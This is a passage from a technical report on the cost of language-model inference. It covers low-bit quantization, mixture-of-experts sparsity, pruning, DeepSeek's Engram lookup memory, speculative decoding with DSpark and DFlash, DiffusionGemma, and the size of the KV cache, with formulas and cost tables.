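|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
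| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Ternary (1.58 bits) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The best results rise almost threefold from 16 to 4 bits, close to the factor of 2.7 that Maskey's formula gives. The formula predicts further gains below 4 bits, but these results show none. The ternary figure of 0.26 is also slightly too high, because these models keep their embeddings and output layer at 4 bits. Counting those bits lowers it to about 0.22.

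The two papers may disagree because Maskey's models had unused capacity, and low precision does little harm to such models. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave the 25-million-parameter models a third as many people to learn, the ternary model stored half as much as the 16-bit one. With the same number of people, the 50-million-parameter ternary model stored 78% as much as its 16-bit counterpart. But all of these models are tiny, with at most 50 million parameters, and most of the table's figures are averages of only two to six training runs. Nobody has shown that the same peak at 4 bits appears in a model a thousand times larger trained on ordinary text.

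Post-training methods did far worse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar used three standard ones to reduce their 16-bit models to 3 bits and to ternary precision, and none kept any measurable knowledge. At 4 bits, the best of four methods kept 0.17 bits of knowledge per parameter, compared with at least 1.0 for quantization-aware training. They didn't test methods that learn their own grid, and they note that other researchers have produced usable 3-bit models by post-training rounding, at least judging by ordinary benchmarks.

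### Can a larger model make up for imprecise weights?

The effective-parameter formula assumes that adding parameters can always make up for lost precision. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the error remains at any model size, and its formula for loss has extra terms that neither more parameters nor more data reduce.

They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which the model has to round to a whole number. The best choice is 0, but while the weight is rounded to 0, training keeps pushing the master copy up, even past 0.25, because the rounded value is still too low. Once the master copy passes 0.5, it rounds to 1, and training pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, so it is wrong a quarter of the time however long training lasts.

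In real models the leftover error is small. When Kim and colleagues trained a 430-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights, activations and gradients, the best recipe they tried raised its loss by 1.1%. But their formula implies that the best precision for training rises with the compute budget, because other errors shrink as models grow. They fitted the formula to models of at most 0.9 billion parameters, so applying it to frontier models is a long extrapolation. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tested models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and found that some layers had to stay at high precision to recover accuracy.

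At very low precision too, it may be enough to keep only a few weights precise. In *pQuant*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 1-bit models improve much less with size than 16-bit models do. They suggest that models normally depend on a small number of important weights and that 1-bit training spreads the importance too evenly. Keeping about 5% of the weights at 8 bits cut perplexity by 32% compared with earlier 1-bit methods, with an average of only about 1.3 bits per weight.

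### How much is left below 4 bits

Halving 4.25 bits per parameter twice leaves just over 1, and methods that share codes between weights can go lower still. The firm limit comes from a counting argument: each stored bit can hold at most one bit of facts. At 4 bits per parameter, the best models in *Linger and Lose* hold 0.31 bits of facts per stored bit, so better storage could shrink the memory needed for a fixed set of facts by at most a factor of 3.2. No similar bound is known for overall capability. The best guide there is Maskey's fitted trend, which gives a 1.5-fold gain from going from 4.25 to 1.25 bits.

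That factor applies to memory, while the amount of arithmetic increases. By the same formula, a 1.25-bit model needs 2.3 times as many parameters as a 4.25-bit model of equal capacity, and so 2.3 times as many multiplications per token. Current chips have no native 1-bit arithmetic for language models, so Maskey's software expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. With a single user, where reading memory is the bottleneck, a 4-billion-parameter model ran 2.8 times as fast with 1-bit weights as with 16-bit weights. In tests of single matrix multiplications, the advantage of low-bit weights had disappeared by a batch size of 256.

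Large providers run batches of that size or more, so for a dense model they would gain little speed from 1-bit weights and would have to do the extra arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models have larger critical batches, so they keep benefiting at larger batch sizes. Smaller weights also let a provider fit a model on fewer chips or keep more conversations in memory.

New chips could strengthen the case for ternary weights. Multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 requires only subtracting, skipping or adding, as Kaushal and colleagues point out, and circuits for that can be much simpler than a multiplier. A chip built for ternary weights would have lower total arithmetic costs than one using 4-bit weights if each operation cost less than about half as much as a 4-bit multiplication.

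## How much of a model needs to run for each token?

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, although a question about French grammar probably needs little of the information about chemistry stored in them. Running only part of the model for each token saves arithmetic, even if the model keeps all its weights at full precision. Most large models now do this with a mixture of experts.

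### How a mixture of experts works

A layer of an ordinary language model consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and usually holds most of the layer's weights. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector *x* by a small matrix to get a score *s* for every expert. It keeps the *k* highest scores and turns them into shares *g*:

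**gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ), summed over the k chosen experts**

The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. If the router picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. The other experts don't run for that token.

Many designs also have shared experts, which process every token and hold what all tokens need. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found in over 300 training runs that a single shared expert works best for large models.

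A router can also end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the rest untrained and overloads the chips that hold those few. The usual fix is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. DeepSeek instead adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how many tokens the expert received. The correction affects which experts the router picks but not how much each one contributes to the output. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed rule assigns experts according to the token itself.

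The active share is the fraction of its parameters that a model uses to process each token. The table includes A.X K2, a Korean model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters according to its developer, Moonshot AI.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 700 billion | 37 billion | 5% |
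| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (without Engram) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

The lowest active share in the table has hardly changed since Kimi K2 came out in July 2025. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or 1.8%, according to Kimi. Attention and the other parts that always run raise its active share to 3.7%.

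### Do the gains flatten?

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with different shares of inactive experts, *S*, and fitted the loss as

**L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e**

*N* is the total number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed amount of training compute and no cap on total parameters, the loss kept falling as *S* approached 1, and the best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones. With a cap on total parameters, the best value of *S* was below 1 for all but the largest models. That value rose with the cap but fell as training compute grew, so a developer with limited memory and plenty of compute would do better with a denser model.

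In Moonshot AI's experiments for Kimi K2, all models had 8 active experts. Using 384 experts in total reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.69 compared with 64 experts, 1.39 compared with 128, and 1.15 compared with 256. Each doubling from 64 to 256 thus reduced compute by a factor of about 1.2. The second doubling saved about as much as the first, but the saving is modest given that each doubling requires nearly twice the memory.

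Tian and colleagues measured what they call efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs for a given loss divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs. The loss was still falling at the smallest active share of experts they tried, 0.8%. But the curve they fitted does flatten. With their constants and experts of about the best size, it is roughly

**leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^(−p)**

where *A* is the active share of experts, and *p* is about 0.65 for a training budget of 10²² FLOP. This gives a leverage of 7 when 3.1% of the experts are active, 11 at 0.8%, and no more than about 14 however small the share gets. The exponent *p* rises with the budget, to about 0.84 at the scale of V4-Pro's training. For a model that already uses only 1.8% of its experts, as Kimi K3 does, the formula allows a further saving of 1.6- to 1.9-fold. This is a fitted trend and a long extrapolation, since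 the training runs behind it used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The leverage also applies to inference if both models train on the same number of tokens. Tian and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did slightly better on benchmarks with a seventh of the arithmetic per token. But it had 17.5 billion parameters in total, so it needed almost three times as much memory.

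Sparsity in the experts also doesn't reduce the arithmetic in attention, which runs for every token. Tian and colleagues found that models did well with 30 to 40% of their arithmetic in attention. In such a model, eliminating the experts' arithmetic entirely would reduce the total only 2.5- to 3.3-fold.

The best share of parameters to activate also depends on the hardware. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, added the size of the experts to Abnar's formula and combined it with a model of how fast a cluster of NVIDIA's B200 chips can train each design. Judged by arithmetic alone, the best designs were the sparsest considered, with about 2% of parameters active. But the sparsest design took up to 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the densest, because the chips spent more time exchanging data and multiplying small matrices. With that time included, the best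 designs activated 3.7 to 8.5% of their parameters.

This may help explain why developers have stayed near 3 to 5%. But Sarkar and colleagues studied training on servers of eight chips, and faster links between more chips would probably favour sparser models.

### Does reasoning suffer more than recall?

Most of these results concern the loss on ordinary text, which can hide differences between abilities. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) by training models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts lowered the training loss and raised scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved only up to a point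 and could then fall as more experts were added.

The gap had two causes. Among models with the same training loss, those that did more arithmetic per token reasoned better. Reasoning was also best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, whereas recall kept improving with more parameters and less data for each. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering closed the gap.

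By this measure, some of the largest models don't have enough training data to support more experts. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter. V4.1-Flash had about 80 per parameter, with 45 trillion tokens and a third as many parameters (not counting its lookup memory). But I wouldn't treat 20 tokens per parameter as a limit, since it comes from models with only 16 layers and a fixed set of training data.

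Abnar and colleagues found a similar weakness in reading comprehension, where the sparser of two models with the same loss on ordinary text tended to do worse. But they also found that writing out intermediate steps helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which fits poorly with Nakamura's result. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which has about a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, reasons comparably well when it can generate more reasoning tokens, though it still has less factual knowledge. V4-Flash also has fewer total parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. It does suggest that a model can make up for doing less arithmetic per token by generating more tokens, which cancels part of the saving.

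### What sparsity does not save

Chips have to hold all the experts because the next token may use any of them. Kimi-K2.5, for example, uses 32 billion parameters per token but takes up about 595 gigabytes even with 4-bit experts (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*). The parameters for any one token would fit on a single H100, but the whole model needs eight.

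When experts are spread over many chips, each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Kimi K2's vectors have 7,168 numbers, and 60 of its layers each use 8 routed experts per token. At one byte per number, a token causes about 7 megabytes of traffic if all its experts are on other chips. Over the 400-gigabit link that each chip had in Kimi K2's training cluster, this would take about 140 microseconds, four times as long as the token's arithmetic takes on an H100 at full 8-bit speed. Links within a server are much faster. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over more chips sped up training only while those chips were in the same server.

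*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that more experts also mean more scores for the router to compute and fewer tokens for each expert. That last effect is why sparse models need such large batches: on an H100, each expert needs about 300 tokens of its own. V4-Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so its critical batch is

**300 × 1,600 billion ÷ 49 billion ≈ 9,800 tokens**

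This assumes that the weights have the same precision as the arithmetic. V4-Pro stores its experts at about 4 bits but multiplies at 8-bit speed, which halves the time needed to read them but not the time needed for the arithmetic. If all its weights were stored at about 4 bits, the critical batch would be about 5,100 tokens on an H100 and about 7,900 on Rubin at its revised bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second.

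In decode, a batch of 10,000 normally requires 10,000 conversations producing text at the same time. With a pass every 20 milliseconds, that is 500,000 tokens per second, or 43 billion a day. A provider with millions of users or a company running thousands of agents on one model can plausibly reach this. A hospital or university that hosts the model for its own staff probably can't.

Small batches are expensive to serve. Reading V4-Pro's 0.85 terabytes of weights once takes about a quarter of a chip-second on H100s, and a batch of 100 tokens already uses nearly all the experts, so it needs nearly all of those weights. At $2 per chip-hour, reading them for a batch that size costs about $1.35 per million tokens, while the arithmetic costs less than 3 cents. Halving the share of the model that is active for each token would halve the arithmetic but double the batch a provider needs to benefit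 fully, so further sparsity mainly helps the largest providers.

### Pruning and inactive neurons

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. Zeros in random places do little to speed up a chip, so NVIDIA's chips support fixed patterns, such as two zeros in every four weights (2:4 sparsity), which in theory doubles the arithmetic speed. For 4-bit numbers, the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, uses a variant that divides every eight weights into four pairs and sets two of the pairs to zero.

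Lee and colleagues applied this variant to the experts of Kimi-K2.5. They chose which pairs to keep and adjusted the remaining weights together, so that each expert's output stayed close to the original. The expert multiplications ran up to 1.65 times as fast on B200 chips, but the whole system served only 1.18 times as many tokens as the fastest unpruned 4-bit version. The rest of the work, such as attention, didn't get any faster. (The fourfold cut in latency they also report is relative to a slower 4-bit system.)

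The pruned model kept 96% of the original's average score over six benchmarks, but its error rate on GSM8K was 11.3%, compared with 6.7% for the same model in ordinary 4-bit form. Smaller models lost more, and one with 30 billion parameters kept only 89% of its average score. A 1.18-fold gain is hardly worth that much damage, since a somewhat smaller model might save as much. Training with the pattern in place might reduce the damage, but the pattern can at most double the speed.

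Another approach is to predict which neurons (individual units) in a feed-forward network will output zero or nearly zero for a given token, and skip their weights. This helps most when the model serves a single user. If each token needs a random 10% of the neurons, a batch of 50 tokens needs more than 99% of them, so the chip still has to read almost all the weights. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) groups the neurons into experts, whose weights form blocks that chips can process efficiently. A developer who trains a mixture of experts from the start already gets most of this benefit.

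### Skipping layers

Early exit saves computation by running easy tokens through only some of the model's layers, rather than by using less of each layer. But later tokens need earlier tokens' keys and values from every layer, and a token that exits early doesn't produce them for the layers it skips.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* avoids this problem when reading input. The upper 20 of its 40 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there. The upper layers also use short-range attention, so the last few prompt tokens still need to go through them. This design cuts the active parameters in prefill from 16 billion to 8 billion and saves nearly half of the arithmetic. DeepSeek describes its performance as comparable to that of the ordinary design. The saving matters for agents, which read far more than they write, but output tokens still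 go through all 40 layers. The depth also doesn't adapt to the difficulty of the prompt.

Looped models instead run the same layers several times for each token, which adds depth without adding weights. This saves memory but not arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that models with more loops do best when a smaller share of their experts is active, so looping and mixture of experts may work well together.

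### Moving stored knowledge to cheaper memory

A model may use several layers to group the tokens of a familiar name and identify what they refer to. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, a memory that replaces some of this work with table lookups.

At each position, Engram takes the last few tokens and merges variants such as capitalised and lower-case forms. A hash function then turns the sequence into the number of the table row to read. Different phrases can get the same row number, so Engram uses several tables with different hash functions. The rows don't depend on the wider context, so the model compares them with the token's current vector to set how much of their content to add.

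Cheng and colleagues kept the total parameters and the arithmetic per token fixed and varied how the inactive parameters were divided between experts and Engram. Putting 20 to 25% of them in Engram worked best, lowering the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model from 1.725 to 1.711. Models with much more in Engram did worse, because lookups can't replace computation.

Of two models with 27 billion parameters, the one with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU's knowledge questions. It gained even more on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (5.0 points), and less on HumanEval's coding problems (3.0) and MATH (2.4). Cheng and colleagues think the lookups free the early layers for other work, in effect making the model deeper.

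Engram can also keep its table in the server's ordinary memory instead of the more expensive memory on the chip. The rows it needs depend only on the text, so the system can fetch them in advance, whereas a router needs the previous layer's output before it can pick experts. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the system by less than 3%.

V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters, about 27% of its inactive parameters. At 8 bits each, they would take up 196 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while the rest of the model needs roughly 300 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per parameter. For each token, the system fetches only 12,288 Engram parameters, or about 12 kilobytes.

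Engram reduces the cost of storing a model's facts but not the number of bits they need, because the counting bound still applies. It also can't yet hold all the facts that a larger model would know, since V4.1-Flash's base model still did worse than V4-Pro's on factual questions. Looking up two to four tokens at a time works better for names and set phrases than for facts that a question describes in unfamiliar words.

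## How far can generating several tokens at once cut the cost?

If each decode pass produced several tokens per conversation instead of one, the model's weights would need to be read only once for all of them. In speculative decoding, a draft model that is cheap to run predicts the next few tokens, and the main model then checks them in one pass. Diffusion language models generate all the tokens in a block of text in parallel.

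### How speculative decoding works

The draft model first proposes a few tokens. The main model, called the target, then processes them all in one pass, as it would a prompt, and so computes its own probabilities at every position. The serving software goes through the draft from left to right. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the target gives it *p*, the software accepts the token with probability

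**min(1, p ÷ q)**

When the software first rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target did, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target's probabilities for the next position. A draft of γ tokens therefore yields between 1 and γ + 1 tokens per pass.

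This rule leaves the target's output distribution unchanged. Suppose the draft model gives "red" 70% and "blue" 30%, while the target gives each 50%. The software accepts a drafted "red" five times in seven, so "red" is drafted and accepted in 50% of all cases. It always accepts a drafted "blue", which covers another 30%. In the remaining 20%, it replaces a rejected "red" with "blue", bringing "blue" to 50% as well. In general, a token is drafted and accepted with probability min(*p*, *q*). The replacement step adds the missing *p* − min(*p*, *q*), because the total probability of rejection equals the total shortfall.

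The acceptance rate α is the overlap between the two distributions, 80% in this example:

**α = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|**

The term after the minus sign is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) train their draft model to minimise this distance directly.

### Tokens per pass

The first token of a pass is certain. A second arrives if the software accepts the first drafted token, a third if it also accepts the next one, and so on. If each acceptance has the same probability α and doesn't depend on the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

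**1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)**

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this gives 3.36 tokens. Even an endless draft would give only 5.

Drafting also takes time. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction *c* of the time of a target pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + γ*c*, as *SpecForge* (2026) explains. At *c* = 5%, the 3.36 tokens give a speedup of 2.8. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured *c* at 12.5% for a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for Llama 3 70B, which would reduce the speedup to 2.2. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafting for an 8-billion-parameter model, *c* was about 37.5%, and the speedup would be only 1.3.

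### Better drafts

Most providers therefore attach a small drafting module to the target model instead of running a separate drafting model. EAGLE-3 uses a single layer that takes the target's internal vectors as input. Its developers reported speedups of up to 6.5-fold for a single user, according to *Exstill*. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Liu and colleagues measured speedups of only 1.6- to 1.8-fold on reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B.

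In multi-token prediction, the developer trains the drafting module together with the model. The method made GLM-4.5-Air 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast in the same tests. The acceptance rate was 92% for the first drafted token but only 38% for the third, probably because the public release includes only the module trained to predict the first token.

EAGLE-3 drafts one token at a time, so its module has to be very shallow to be fast. In *DFlash*, Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) draft up to 16 tokens in one pass with a block-diffusion model, which fills in a row of blanks at once. The single pass leaves time for the drafter to have five layers. It made two small Qwen models 4.9 times as fast on average, about 2.4 times the speedup of EAGLE-3 with a similar number of drafted tokens. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) found a smaller advantage in vLLM, where an improved block-diffusion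 drafter gave a 2.59-fold speedup and EAGLE-3 gave a 1.48-fold speedup.

Tokens drafted in parallel may not fit together, because the drafter picks each one separately. If the reply could be "of course" or "no problem", it may propose "of problem". DSpark, from DeepSeek and Peking University, still drafts in parallel but adds a small step that adjusts each token's probabilities to the token drawn just before it. With seven drafted tokens and Qwen3-4B as the target model, DSpark averaged 5.6 tokens per pass of the target on mathematics, compared with 4.6 for EAGLE-3, and 3.5 on chat, compared with 2.4.

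### When speculation lowers the cost

Speculation makes each user's text arrive faster, but it never reduces the target model's arithmetic. With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, the target model processes five tokens for every 3.36 it produces, so the arithmetic per token rises by about half. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile only when the chips would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory.

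DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows where the saving ends. On H100s, reading its weights once takes about 0.25 chip-seconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 50 microseconds. At $2 per chip-hour, with free drafting and no attention or network costs, a million tokens would cost:

| Conversations served at once | One token per pass | Four drafted tokens, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.141 | $0.042 |
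| 3,000 | $0.047 | $0.041 |
| 10,000 | $0.028 | $0.041 |

Speculation stops saving money at about 3,400 simultaneous conversations. Below that, it helps a provider fill the large batches that mixture-of-experts models need, since 1,000 conversations with five tokens each make a batch of 5,000. But the model is still cheapest to run with 5,000 or more conversations and no speculation.

Chen and colleagues measured the same pattern on a B200 chip, with Llama 3.1 8B answering school mathematics questions. In the EAGLE-3 rows, the draft is a tree that includes several alternatives for each position:

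| Speedup over ordinary decoding | 1 request | 8 requests | 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3, 10 drafted tokens | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| EAGLE-3, 60 drafted tokens | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| DFlash, 10 drafted tokens | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With 60 drafted tokens for each of 32 requests, the target must check about 1,900 tokens per pass, far above the critical batch of roughly 300 for a dense model. Most of that work is wasted, because each request keeps fewer than five of its 60 tokens. Short drafts lose less of their speedup as the number of requests grows. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an EAGLE draft of three tokens still gave a 1.21-fold speedup with 128 requests, down from 1.73-fold with one.

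Long contexts make speculative decoding worthwhile in more cases. Each request has to read its own KV cache, but a single read can serve several of its drafted tokens. Long contexts also fill the chip's memory, which limits batch size. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) could fit only 24 requests with 32,000-token prompts on their hardware. At every batch size, checking drafts was relatively cheaper with these prompts than with short ones.

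The drafter also has to work well with long contexts. A drafter that Chen and colleagues trained on short texts produced 4.9 tokens per pass with 4,000 tokens of context, but 3.6 with 16,000. After brief training on longer texts, it produced 6.1 with 16,000.

### DSpark in production

DeepSeek used to draft only one token at a time for V4, because longer fixed-length drafts reduced total output under heavy load. DSpark drafts five and estimates how likely the target model is to accept each one. A scheduler then ranks the drafted tokens from all current requests and gives the target model as many to check as will maximise expected output per second. To keep the output distribution unchanged, the decision to check a token must not depend on which token the drafter sampled.

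Cheng and colleagues found on live traffic that DSpark made V4-Flash 60 to 85% faster for each user, and V4-Pro 57 to 78% faster, at the same total output. A provider can instead hold speed constant and serve more users. At 80 tokens per second per user, V4-Flash produced 51% more tokens on the same hardware, which cuts the cost per token by about a third. V4-Pro produced 52% more at 35 tokens per second per user. These gains are relative to the older one-token drafts, so the saving over ordinary decoding is probably larger.

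The gains also show that DeepSeek's chips had unused arithmetic capacity. Cheng and colleagues say that limited cache memory and too few requests often keep batches well below the size that would saturate the chips. As load rises, the scheduler checks fewer tokens per request. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses DSpark instead of the earlier multi-token prediction module.

### The extra cost with mixture-of-experts models

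When a mixture-of-experts model serves few users, each drafted token may need experts that the chip would not otherwise read. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that drafting three tokens at a time made Mixtral, an early model with eight large experts per layer, 39% faster on code but 54% slower on mathematics.

Newer models, which have many small experts, slow down less when checking several tokens at once. Ranjan and colleagues tested ten models with 30 billion to a trillion parameters. In the four for which they give full counts, checking four tokens required 2.4 to 3.1 times as many experts as processing one, because neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. For Qwen3-30B at 8 bits, checking four tokens took 1.2 times as long as producing one, compared with about twice as long for Mixtral. Reading experts accounted for only a third of Qwen3-30B's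 running time, because its attention layers used memory bandwidth poorly.

Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, calculated the draft length at each position that would minimise the expected time for one such model, Qwen3-Coder-30B with EAGLE-3, to reproduce a known text. The speedup levelled off at 2.34-fold, with drafts averaging 2.8 tokens, even when the method could choose drafts of up to 12. This limit applies to one drafter serving one user, and a better drafter can exceed it. On a newer chip, DFlash made the same model 3.5 times as fast on a set of coding problems.

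DFlash still sped up that model 3.1-fold with 32 requests, while its speedup on the dense Qwen3-8B fell from 4.2-fold to 2.4-fold. We would expect this difference because a mixture of experts has a larger critical batch.

### Proved limits on guessing ahead

A drafter can't reliably guess what the target will say if the target itself chooses at random. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, turned this into a theorem. Let *P* be the number of tokens the target can check in one pass without slowing down, and let μ be the average entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty. Then

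**expected tokens per pass ≤ ((μ + μ₂) ÷ μ²) × ln P + a constant**

where μ₂ is the average squared logarithm of the probability of the token drawn. As *P* grows, the best achievable number approaches ln *P* ÷ μ. An entropy of μ is equivalent to a choice among e^μ equally likely tokens, and a tree of *P* tokens that branches that many ways at each step is about ln *P* ÷ μ steps deep.

The entropy averaged 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.15 for Llama 3.3 70B over five kinds of task. With *P* = 300, the approximation gives about 8 tokens per pass for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one. The exact bound is much looser at this value of *P*, at 36 and 66 tokens per pass. Since the limit grows with the logarithm of *P*, doubling the number of tokens checked eventually adds only one token per pass for the smaller model.

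The proof assumes that the drafter costs nothing to run, follows a fixed rule and has the target's exact probabilities. It also assumes that uncertainty at each step is independent of the text so far, which Pankratov and Alistarh acknowledge is unrealistic. They estimate that imperfect guesses account for a roughly twofold gap between EAGLE-3 and the theoretical limit. *Speculative Sampling via Exponential Races* (2025) derives another upper bound from the divergence between draft and target, but that bound is loose for short drafts.

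Entropy also isn't fixed for a given capability. If the target model always picks the most likely token, its output contains no randomness and the theorem sets no useful limit. Training can make a model less varied without making it less able. The amount of arithmetic is a firmer limit, because the target model still has to process every token it produces.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model doesn't need the separate check. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block on each pass. It finishes the block after about 12 passes, so it produces around 20 tokens per pass. It then adds the block to the context and starts the next one. Google DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary model with 3.8 billion active parameters, on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training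 used.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares it with Gemma 4 and other diffusion models when serving a single user:

| Model | Tokens per second | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, multi-token prediction | 303 | 88.3% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| DiffusionGemma, in parallel | 1,479 | 69.1% | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 204 | 84.2% | 79.8% | 71.4% |
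| Mercury 2, high effort | 600 | 91.7% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 375 | 80.0% | 68.7% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 49 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 28.6% |

The last three models ran on other hardware or at higher precision, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, and doing so recovers most of the lost score on AIME and GPQA Diamond (third row). Much of the loss on those two tests therefore seems to come from writing tokens in parallel rather than from the retraining. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, most of the loss remains.

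For a provider with many users, DiffusionGemma is more expensive to run than its speed suggests. Each pass processes 256 tokens to produce about 20, so each finished token takes about 13 times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding. With about 32 or more simultaneous requests, the ordinary Gemma 4 produces more total text on the same chip. Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its software for large batches, and doing so may raise that threshold somewhat. Diffusion also reads the KV cache far less often per token, which could help agents with long contexts, but the report doesn't test this under realistic traffic.

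### Why dependent tokens are hard to write together

On each pass, a diffusion model chooses its tokens independently of one another, so it faces the same "of problem" clash as a parallel drafter. If "of course" and "no problem" are equally likely, independent choices give a nonsensical pair half the time, however good the model is. Information theory gives the smallest possible error, measured as the divergence between the true distribution and any set of independent choices:

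**Σ H(xᵢ) − H(x₁, …, xₙ)**

*H* is entropy, so this is the uncertainty of the tokens taken separately minus their uncertainty taken together. For the two phrases it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is zero only if the tokens are independent.

This limit is firm within a single pass, but more passes can avoid it because it comes only from dependence among tokens chosen in the same pass. For example, a model can generate 255 random digits in one pass and their checksum in a second. Training can also remove the dependence by making the model produce one phrasing consistently. DiffusionGemma's final training stage, which rewarded both good answers and fast completion, lowered the model's entropy and raised its output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20.

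Generating tokens in parallel also leaves less room for step-by-step computation. An ordinary model runs through all its layers 256 times to write 256 tokens, and each run can build on the results of the last. DiffusionGemma needs only about 12 runs to write the same number. This may be why it scored 19 points lower than Gemma 4 on AIME, a set of competition problems, but less than half a point lower on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter answers than Gemma 4, which could explain part of the AIME loss.

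## How small can the context cache be in a model designed for it?

Generating several tokens in one pass lets them share a read of the key-value cache, but the cache stays as large as before. Its size depends on the model's attention layers. Each layer has several heads, and each head compares its own query vector for the current token with the stored keys. In the standard design, every key-value head in every layer stores one key and one value per token, so

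**cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value**

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and a head dimension (the length of each key or value vector) of 128. Its cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token at 16 bits per number. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that one conversation of 128,000 tokens adds 42 gigabytes to the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. In a batch, the caches take more memory than the weights once the conversations total about 430,000 tokens, for example 64 conversations of 6,700 tokens each.

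### Why agents make the cache a main cost

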